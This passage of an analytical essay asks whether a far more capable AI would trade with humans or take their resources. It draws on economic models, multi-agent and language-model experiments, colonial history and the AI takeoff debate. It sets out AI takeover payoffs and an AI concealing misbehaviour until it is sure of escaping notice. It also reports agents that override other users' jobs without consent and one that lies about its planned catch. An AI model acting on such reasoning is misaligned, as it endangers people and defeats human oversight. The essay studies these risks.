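Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a great deal of useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers. Grace is responding to the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire them. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass, or about 70 grams a day for a small animal by Grace's estimate. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which a human cleaner would charge about $35 an hour to clean.

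Nobody can get this work out of ants by force. In Grace's view, the deal fails because people can't tell ants what they want done or what they would give in return, and because an ant may be unable to keep a commitment for even five minutes. This barrier wouldn't exist between AI systems and people.

Communication doesn't always lead to trade. People own dogs and horses and communicate with them well enough to train them, and slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but in both cases the stronger side used communication mainly to give orders. Human workers might also be a risk to an AI. If one worker in a hundred would sabotage the machines, guarding against it could cost more than all the work was worth.

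A more basic difficulty is that ants can do things that people can't, while an AI may eventually be able to replace people at every job. Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

Grace also points out that even a creature with no skills can get out of the way. If ants would leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey, both they and the householder would be better off than if the householder had to kill them. But the householder won't offer honey worth more than the effort of removing the ants by force. As an AI gets better at gathering, it can remove people with less effort, so it would offer them less to move.

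How long the weak stay useful also depends on what the strong agent gets better at. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein extend Smith's argument. They say a more capable AI may gain *more* from trade, because its computing power becomes too valuable to spend on lesser work. In their example, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers hires people to look after its servers. They say this holds "under the right conditions", and Ada's farm illustrates one of them.

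When Ada became a thousand times better at both crops, her gain from trade stayed at ten sacks. Suppose instead that only her wheat had improved, so that an acre gives her 10,000 sacks of wheat or, as before, five bales of flax. To grow ten bales of flax, she would have to use two acres and give up 20,000 sacks of wheat. If she buys the flax from Ben for ten sacks, she gains 19,990. Taking his acre would gain her only 10,000, so she would do better to trade even if she were certain that the theft would succeed. Forcing him to grow the flax for nothing would gain her only ten sacks more than trading.

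A jump in only some capabilities can therefore leave weaker agents safer than before, while a jump in all capabilities puts them at risk. Salib and Goldstein think AI might become far better than people at most tasks but worse at a seemingly random few. They don't expect this to last, but note that robots may remain clumsier than human hands at some delicate work for a long time.

### Contracts and the balance of power

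Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property, and sue for damage, as it already does for corporations. They start from the position of an advanced AI under existing law. It is the property of a company that may delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. Each side would like to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein use these illustrative payoffs:

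| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each gain more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A promise not to delete it isn't very credible, because people would have to give something up to keep it. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract.

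Humans and an AI can, however, sign small contracts that a court can enforce. The AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Property rights also give the AI something to lose, which raises the chance of winning it would need for an attack to break even.

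Peace still isn't certain, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack as well. The rights therefore have to give each side reason to believe that the other means to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, although neither group was vastly more capable than the other.

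The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the agents are patient enough. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is now patience from one exchange to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so no number of exchanges is enough for a less patient agent. If the two sides trade once a day, each must value next year's gains at at least a little over 80 percent of this year's.

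With a wider gap, an AI must value future gains more if it is to go on sharing. Suppose that the AI becomes ten times better at using resources, so that a successful attack is worth 50,000 to it, while an exchange is still worth 3. It must now value next year's gains at about 98 percent of this year's. An AI that saw a 3 percent chance each year of losing its position would value them too little. But if the AI improved unevenly, each exchange might also become more valuable, and the AI might not need to value future gains any more than before.

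Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation ends if an AI can defeat people with almost no loss to itself and has nothing to gain from them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. But they also say that if energy were what limited an AI, it could have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve well before it was omnipotent. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* gives another reason to expect trade to stop early. In its two-agent model, neither agent buys from the other unless doing so would at least double the benefit each gets per dollar, because money an agent spends on itself stays with it. Trade can therefore end while both agents would still gain from each purchase.

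Critics of such schemes also argue that negotiation needs a balance of power. Two nuclear states can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one of them finds a way to win with near certainty, it loses its main reason to hold back. An AI might accept a deal while it is weak and keep it only until it is strong enough to take over. In nature, predators coexist with the prey they depend on, but an invasive species can displace a native one that lives in the same way. AI may be more like the invasive species, because companies are designing it to do what people do.

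Some figures from Salib and Goldstein suggest that this condition is slightly wrong. Suppose that a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 percent, it expects 76 percent from a war and people expect 4 percent, which still leaves 20 percent to bargain over. People would get a much worse deal, but both sides would still prefer it to fighting.

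So a deal can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if fighting would destroy enough to make the deal worthwhile for the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that people might build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people, because most human computing doesn't need such chips. But a much more capable AI might disable the system before attacking.

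Their scheme also depends on avoiding jumps. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power would change the payoffs, and people who expected one would have less reason to honour the AIs' other rights. They would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI become uncontrollable, even if it had done no harm yet. If the rules worked, contracts could help keep the peace during a gradual transition, but they would offer very little protection if a jump happened anyway.

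### An AI that can't control its helpers

A strong agent might also hold back because it fears what it would have to create. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in a "jungle" economy where any agent can take everything from any weaker one. The AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. It can take more resources from agents it has already overtaken.

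In the simplest version of the model, the AI can increase its power only by using up resources it has already taken. If the next step requires more than it has, the AI gets stuck, even if it could take far more at higher levels of power. An AI that jumped over that step would not get stuck. A gradual climb can therefore stop at an intermediate stage even if nobody has built a defence there, although the model gives no reason to think that such a step exists in the real world.

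Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would take that AI's resources, and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI, which faces the same problem of control that people face with AI, foresees this outcome and never switches the specialist on.

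The paperclip AI employs research AIs because they can't take anything from it by force. It therefore gets better at using resources without getting better at taking them, and has to get what it needs through voluntary trade. This is the least threatening way for an efficiency gap to open. Gans concludes that the existence of such an AI can't make people worse off.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Gans says the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and that the paper can't settle whether it could. An AI might also be better than people at giving its helpers the right goals. Or it could run more copies of itself, which would start with the same goals and add to its strength without having to specialise in power. People might also build the power-seeking specialist themselves, perhaps as a weapon. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming an AI strong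 enough to control any sub-agents. Still, Gans gives a reason an AI might delay a jump in its own power. If people find it hard to align a more capable successor, an early AI might too.

### Caring a little

Trade, threats and contracts protect weaker agents less as the efficiency gap widens, but a strong agent that cared about weaker ones might spare them however far ahead it was. Whether it would depends partly on how it measures what it gives up by sparing them.

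If Ada acquires more land, Ben's acre becomes a smaller share of what she could have. It is about 1 percent when she owns a hundred acres and 0.01 percent when she owns ten thousand. But if she gets better at using land, she gives up more wheat by sparing Ben's acre, ten sacks a season before the leap and 10,000 after it. Suppose she would give up to a thousandth of her harvest for Ben's sake. Then she takes his acre when she owns a hundred and spares it when she owns ten thousand, however productive she is. If she would instead give up to fifty sacks a season, she spares his acre before the leap and takes it afterwards.

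Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that an AI with goals unrelated to ours would kill people if it could use their resources. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and that killing them is probably easier than protecting everything the AI owns from a rival. He answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by noting that the horse population fell sharply after the car was invented.

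Christiano disagrees about the odds in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50 percent than to 99. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a very faint wish for people to survive would outweigh so small a gain. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar figure by considering delay. Keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

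These estimates are all shares, and the absolute amounts are enormous. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, but that is several thousand times the power that humanity uses. An AI that valued each extra unit of energy as much as the last would still see leaving that energy to people as a large loss. Christiano's argument works only if the AI is willing to give up more for people as its resources grow, like a person who always gives the same percentage of their income to charity.

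Soares's second reason matters less for an AI that is very far ahead. Such an AI could take away people's advanced chips, or watch people closely, using a tiny fraction of its resources. People would survive but lose all their power. An AI only slightly ahead would find this much harder, and killing most people might be its easiest way to win a conflict. On this point the argument from efficiency gaps may be backwards, because an AI with a little concern for people could be more dangerous at an intermediate stage than after a jump.

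Yudkowsky and Soares have another objection, which doesn't depend on how many resources sharing would use. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they ask what an AI would do if it cared slightly about free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish that fit within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might separate people so that they couldn't kill one another, then grant their wishes, and all but the most cautious would ruin their own minds or lives. They think most ways of reading such a goal would turn out badly for people, even before the AI's other preferences distorted it.

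Christiano's figures are a good reply to the claim that an AI would kill people just for their atoms or sunlight, but they don't show that its slight concern would be for the things people care about. People, for example, care somewhat about cattle, but keep more than a billion of them alive mostly for meat and milk.

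## What happens in experiments and in history when agents are unequal?

### Apples and wolves

Experimenters can test whether AI agents learn to take by putting them in a small world where taking is sometimes rewarded. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with two games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and score a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back after a delay that the experimenters set. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit scores no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

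The agents started with no strategy and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They mostly left each other alone where apples grew back quickly. They fired more often where apples were scarce and where a hit kept the other agent out for longer. Both conditions raise the value of a successful attack, so this roughly matches the break-even formula. Where apples grew back too fast for one agent to pick them all, even very patient agents didn't learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain.

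Otherwise, more patient agents attacked more. Thompson's model predicts the reverse, because a ruler taxes people if he is patient and robs them if he is not. But Thompson's ruler wants what people produce, while agents in Gathering only eat apples and produce nothing that other agents want. Patience therefore just makes an agent care more about the quiet period after an attack.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) also compares two sizes of neural network, treating size as a rough measure of the agents' cognitive capacity. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more, however scarce the apples were.

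In the second game, Wolfpack, the result was the opposite, and the larger networks hunted alone less often. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance scores. Each wolf scores more if both are close, on the theory that two wolves can guard a carcass better than one.

The results differ because extra capacity helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its neighbour, but it needs skill to hit a moving rival with a beam. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is hard. Under many settings both games have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the difference couldn't have been predicted from the payoffs alone.

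This counts against any general claim that more capable agents take more. It is weaker evidence about efficiency gaps, because Leibo and colleagues don't report any games between a large network and a small one. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) similarly finds that whether more sophisticated language-model agents do better or worse as a group depends on how much of the resource there is for each of them. Agents that can't attack may learn to trade. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four equally able agents learned to swap food, but only when darkness kept them together around a campfire for long enough.

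### Unequal people and a common fund

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with people who were unequal in endowment and productivity. In each round of the game, two players each receive an endowment of money and decide how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply each contribution by that player's productivity and split the fund equally. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, a contribution of 10 gives 8 to each of them, so the pair gains 6 but the contributor loses 2.

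Players who meet repeatedly can keep each other contributing by threatening to stop. The threat works if each player expects to lose more from the other's withdrawal than they would gain by keeping their own money. For two players who contribute everything, the condition is

δ × partner's productivity × partner's endowment ≥ (2 − own productivity) × own endowment

where δ is now the chance of another round, which has the same effect as patience. Both players have to meet the condition. A rich player with a poor partner has a lot to gain by keeping their money, and the partner can't withhold much in return.

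Hauser and colleagues tested five versions of the game. The last column of the table applies the condition to each.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
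| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 1.11 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so in the last version nothing can keep both players contributing everything. Cooperation is slightly easier to sustain than between equals when the richer player is also the more productive one, because that player loses only 5 on a contribution of 100 and has little reason to hold back.

Full cooperation is still impossible if the money is divided too unequally. If the two players are equally productive, neither can receive more than 80 percent of the money without ruling out full cooperation. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player can receive up to about 93 percent. Hauser and colleagues also simulated players who change strategy as they learn, and cooperation never took hold when one player received almost everything.

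About 40 pairs of people then played each version online. Pairs in which the richer player was more productive gained the most. In these pairs, most of the richer players gave the same *share* of their money as their partners, even though that meant giving three times as much. When the richer players were less productive, they often gave only the same amount as their partners, and cooperation soon broke down.

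Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the comparison in person as part of a study with more than 1,600 participants. Both players gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds when the richer one was more productive, and in 18.3 percent when the richer one was less productive. But in another game, where the fund paid out only if contributions reached a target, unequal endowments made groups worse off even when the richer player was more productive.

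Wang and colleagues think the players disagreed about what was fair, since a rich player may want everyone to give the same amount and a poor one may want everyone to give the same share. Unequal pairs missed the target most often in the first few rounds, so some unequal agents may need time to settle on terms, and a sudden jump would leave them without it. The evidence for this is thin because the players' endowments never changed during the experiment, and unequal groups of four did badly throughout.

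These results are the closest laboratory equivalent of a switching point. A player who is richer and more productive keeps sharing until the gap reaches a certain size, and beyond that has no reason to share. But the worst a player could do was keep their own money, since nobody could take anyone else's. A productive player's contributions also enriched both players, while Ada's leap in productivity enriched only Ada.

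### Language models that bargain

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees, without consulting them during the haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the agent and $38 with Haiku.

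The employees hardly noticed the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This matters for step 4 because people can't respond to a gap they can't see, even if it grows slowly.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over how much a buyer would order from a supplier and at what price. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 52 percent of the joint profit. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini took 35 percent as the buyer, about 17 percentage points less than the stronger model had. The weakest class of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19 percent of negotiations, which the strongest class never did.

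Models with high general ability didn't always win, however. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Patience mattered more than a model's ability or maker. In negotiations between models of the same family, the buyer's share went from 26 percent when the instructions made the seller more patient to 67 percent when they made the buyer more patient. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also suggests that an advantage can depend on the role, since the choice of model made much more difference to sellers than to buyers. When the old GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percent.

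Better bargaining may make a strong agent less likely to turn to theft, because it would lose more by ending trade. In the break-even formula, bargaining skill raises *t*, the share that the strong agent gets through trade. If a strong agent owns 1 unit of resources against the weak agent's 100 and uses them twice as efficiently, bargaining that raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.67 raises its break-even chance from 0.26 to 0.34. But if it is 500 times as efficient, the same improvement raises the break-even chance only from 0.0109 to 0.0112.

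None of these studies offered the stronger agent an alternative to trade, so they measure how a gap affects the division of gains from sharing, but can't show when an agent would stop sharing. An agent might also fail to use its advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave models strong or weak bargaining positions by varying their time pressure and what they could fall back on if no deal was made. The models mostly ignored their position when choosing opening offers, and they conceded more when they were strong. They belonged to the GPT-4 generation, so these results are probably a poor guide to what current models would do.

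### Language models that share a resource

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests step 1 much more directly. In its simulation, SovSim, language-model agents share a common resource, and one of them has the formal right to take everything left in the pool. If that agent took it all, this would suggest some models stop sharing once nothing prevents them from taking. But the dominant agent gets its power from the rules of the game, not from being more capable, and it runs no risk of failing. The simulation resembles the situation after a jump, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would behave on the way there.

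In another setting, the stronger models were more restrained. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) simulates agents that fish from a shared lake for up to twelve months, and the stock collapses if they take too much. In groups that mixed strong and weak models, the strong ones proposed more sustainable fishing, and they cut their own catch to prevent a collapse when the others took too much. These agents had no special power to take from the rest, and each needed the lake to last. Thompson gives the same reason for a patient ruler to leave its subjects something.

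Strength also mattered less than disposition in some experiments. *Social Priors* (2026) added an agent trained to be antisocial to a group of four ordinary agents that could sustain a fishery on their own. No group with the fifth agent lasted the full twelve months. In one run, this agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. It then promised to take 10, privately planned to take 12, and prepared an excuse. In a survival simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents could attack one another or share, and only GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked.

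Agents can also share badly when none is stronger than the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent act for everyone. It tested five models in 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. It compared the results model by model and didn't test whether a strong agent exploits a weak one.

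The separate agents did worse than the single agent in every setting. With the computing budget, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. The difference was smaller in the code queue, where the separate agents achieved 81 percent and the single agent 92 percent.

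Most of this seems to have happened because no one decided whose work mattered most, not because agents stole from each other. In the largest teams sharing the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. But GPT and Qwen agents did cancel or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, just as Ada's theft of Ben's acre would raise the valley's total harvest.

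Paliskara and colleagues also tried several remedies. In the group orders and bookings, written rules against overriding other users' requests helped a little, but agents kept breaking them. A software check that stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages worked better. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, 73 percent succeeded with the check and 46 percent without it. This somewhat supports step 4, since the check helped only because someone had built it before the agents met. But nobody has tested whether such a check would restrain an agent clever enough to look for a way around it.

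### Trade and dispossession in North America

All of these experiments set the gap before play begins. Hauser and colleagues varied its size, and the bargaining studies did so more roughly by pairing models of different strength. None of them let one agent pull ahead quickly in some runs and slowly in others. In some other laboratory games, bargaining power shifts partway through, but these mainly test whether the weaker side will strike first. Evidence on the effect of speed therefore has to come mostly from history, where much else changes at the same time.

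European colonists and Native Americans traded widely for generations, although writers on AI sometimes use the conquest of North America as an example of a stronger group that took things instead of trading. The same colonies often did both. In 1620, about a hundred English settlers landed at Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts, and half of them died that winter. A recent epidemic had killed most of the people on that stretch of coast. In the spring of 1621, Massasoit, the leader of the Wampanoag, made a treaty of mutual defence with the settlers because he wanted allies against the Narragansett, whom the epidemic had largely spared.

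The Wampanoag's sudden loss of power led first to an alliance with the settlers, who were too few to take much and needed food. Over the following decades, the two sides exchanged furs and corn for cloth and metal tools. Wampum, the shell beads that Native people made, was legal currency in Massachusetts for a time. The peace with the Wampanoag lasted more than fifty years, but it didn't cover all Native peoples. In 1637, colonists and their Native allies burned a Pequot fort and killed several hundred people.

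The balance with the Wampanoag shifted slowly. About 20,000 English people arrived in the 1630s, and smallpox killed many more Native people. By 1675, colonists outnumbered them in southern New England by more than two to one. Beaver had become scarce, so the Wampanoag had less to sell, and the settlers wanted land for their growing families and their cattle. Until 1675, the settlers had bought much of their land, sometimes from people in debt to them. That year, Massasoit's son Metacom went to war against the colonists. The colonists won, sold hundreds of captives into slavery, and took much of the land that remained.

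This fits the break-even formula quite well. The colonists gained less from trade as the beaver ran out, and their chance of winning a war rose as their numbers grew. But it offers little support for step 4, because the Wampanoag had an intermediate stage that lasted half a century and still ended it without lasting protection.

The Cherokee, in the Southeast, had more time and made more use of it. In the eighteenth century, they and their neighbours sold the British tens of thousands of deerskins a year. But trade also left them in debt, and in 1773 the Creek and Cherokee gave up about two million acres in Georgia to clear what they owed to traders. After the American Revolution, many Cherokee took up commercial farming. In the 1820s, they adopted a writing system, wrote a constitution, and started a newspaper. They also defended their interests through politics and law. They sent delegations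 to Washington and went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory.

The Cherokee still lost their land. Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. In 1838, soldiers began to force the Cherokee west. About 4,000 of roughly 16,000 people died, according to a common estimate.

Native nations' relative power had fallen gradually. Georgia's population rose from about 83,000 in 1790 to 517,000 in 1830. Cotton had made southern land much more valuable, and prospectors had found gold in the Cherokee part of Georgia. Britain and Spain had also withdrawn from the region, so Native nations could no longer play one power off against another. In Thompson's terms, they had lost the protection that comes from rival rulers. Greed for land and gold might have caused the removal even if the balance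 of power had not changed since 1800, though the war would have been much harder.

The Cherokee did most of what the argument from efficiency gaps expects weaker agents to do in an intermediate stage, but their protections depended on courts and a Congress that the stronger side controlled. The slow shift in power still gave them a real chance of protection, though not a very good one. The Indian Removal Act would have failed if three House members had changed their votes, whereas a sudden conquest would not have been put to a vote.

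### Muskets in New Zealand

The Māori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century are a better example of a gap that opened suddenly. Māori groups had long fought one another with similar weapons. European ships called most often in the far north, where the Ngāpuhi lived, so the Ngāpuhi could buy muskets before most of their rivals. In 1820, one of their leaders, Hongi Hika, travelled to England and received many gifts. On the way home, he exchanged most of them in Sydney for several hundred muskets.

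Within months of his return in 1821, Hongi led a large force against groups further south that had few guns or none. His campaigns over the next few years killed or enslaved thousands of people, but the Ngāpuhi rarely stayed to occupy the land they overran. Captives grew potatoes and prepared flax, which the Ngāpuhi could sell for more muskets. The Ngāpuhi had become much better at gathering but hardly better at production, like the Viking raiders who didn't need to farm well.

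The others bought muskets as fast as they could. By the 1830s most groups had them, attackers could no longer count on an easy victory, and the fighting died down. Historians often estimate that these wars, including those between other groups, killed around 20,000 people, perhaps a fifth of the population.

Of the three cases, this is the closest to the jump the argument describes. The two sides had similar languages, customs and economies, and one of them gained a large military advantage within a few years. The violence rose when the gap opened and fell after it closed. But muskets weren't the only cause. Hongi had old defeats to avenge, including a battle in 1807 in which two of his brothers died. Potatoes, another European import, fed war parties on much longer journeys. The spread of Christianity may have helped end the wars.

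There is also no matching case in which muskets reached every group at the same slow pace. If they had, wars would probably still have happened, but with fewer massacres of people who couldn't shoot back. The comparison with North America doesn't settle whether sudden gaps do more harm, either. The slow shift there cost the Wampanoag and the Cherokee most of their land for good, while most of Hongi's surviving victims were able to return home or rebuild. They could do so largely because European traders would sell muskets to anyone with enough flax or potatoes, so the Ngāpuhi couldn't keep their lead.

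## Would gradual improvement keep agents close to one another?

Step 4 of the argument from efficiency gaps assumes that when improvement is gradual, rivals can keep up, as Hongi's rivals did once they had muskets. For that to happen, the leading agent has to pass through every level of capability on its way up, and its rivals have to rise with it. A company whose models get slightly better every week meets the first condition, but it might still leave the other companies far behind.

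### Does capability pass through every level?

Christiano argues that progress will be continuous because engineers who can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year. A slightly worse version of a machine that transforms the world would already be changing it a good deal. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his examples of gradual progress include ships, computers, chess programs and world output. Even the Industrial Revolution is hard to find on a chart of British output, which looks like a smooth exponential curve. Christiano also expects AI developers to compete to make their systems useful, so they would make any easy improvement long before it could grow into a large one. He gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

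Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has forerunners, but he denies that a forerunner with most of the technology has most of the effect, or even a tenth of it. In an online argument with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain technology, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

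Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. A company that designed brilliant products for years without hiring anyone to sell them would also see its sales leap once it did, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear physics either. The brain that made flint tools and outwitted rivals was general enough to build reactors, so he concludes that some small change to a mind must open up many fields at once. He is probably right that such changes exist. But developers looking for one might still get partial benefits on the way, and one case from evolution can't settle the matter.

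Technological progress has sometimes clearly jumped. In 2020, AI Impacts reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. One was the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the length of the longest span in the world. Most of the ten threatened nobody, but three were weapons, including the atomic bomb, and a sudden improvement in weapons makes an agent suddenly better at gathering resources. AI Impacts looked at many of these trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally.

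Yudkowsky expects AI to break from trend mainly because it can work on its own successors. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human's could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why computer chips would then keep improving at the old pace. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it.

So far, events have fit Christiano's view. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI accounts for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working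 alone. AI that doubles the pace of research has therefore arrived before AI that multiplies it a thousandfold. But METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

### Steady capability and sudden conduct

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago tested the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction would keep growing if each fission caused more than one further fission on average, and level off if it caused fewer. Over the course of a day, Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little at a time, until the average reached 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, whereas at 0.9994 it would have leveled off.

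Yudkowsky tells this story as a warning about AI that improves itself in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical as his team added the 57th layer, so the abrupt change didn't surprise anyone there, but no one has a similar calculation for AI.

An agent's behavior can change just as abruptly when its chance of success passes the break-even chance. Suppose Ada has a 40 percent chance of driving Ben off his land, her chance rises by one percentage point a month, and her break-even chance is 50.05 percent. She leaves him alone for ten months and attacks in the eleventh, even though her chance rose no more that month than in any other. Ben could have foreseen the attack by measuring her strength, but not by watching only her behavior.

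Yudkowsky makes the same point about concealment. An AI that can hide most of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because discovery would ruin its plans, but that reason disappears once it is sure it can hide everything. Suppose that acting unseen gains an AI 1 unit and that discovery costs it 99. It behaves well when its chance of escaping notice is 90 or even 98 percent, but acts when the chance rises above 99 percent. Its developers might take the long period of good behaviour as evidence that it was safe.

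This is a serious problem for step 4. Even if capability passes through every intermediate level, behavior may not reveal it, and people often prepare only after something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky doubts they would prepare much even then. He points out that governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

### Task lengths, indexes and tests

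The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Each step was about tenfold or less, but the total increase was more than a thousandfold.

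The pace has also quickened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and notes that much larger training runs hadn't produced any very large jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 110 days by November 2026, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had already reported a tenfold pace early that year and included a forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hasn't slowed yet.

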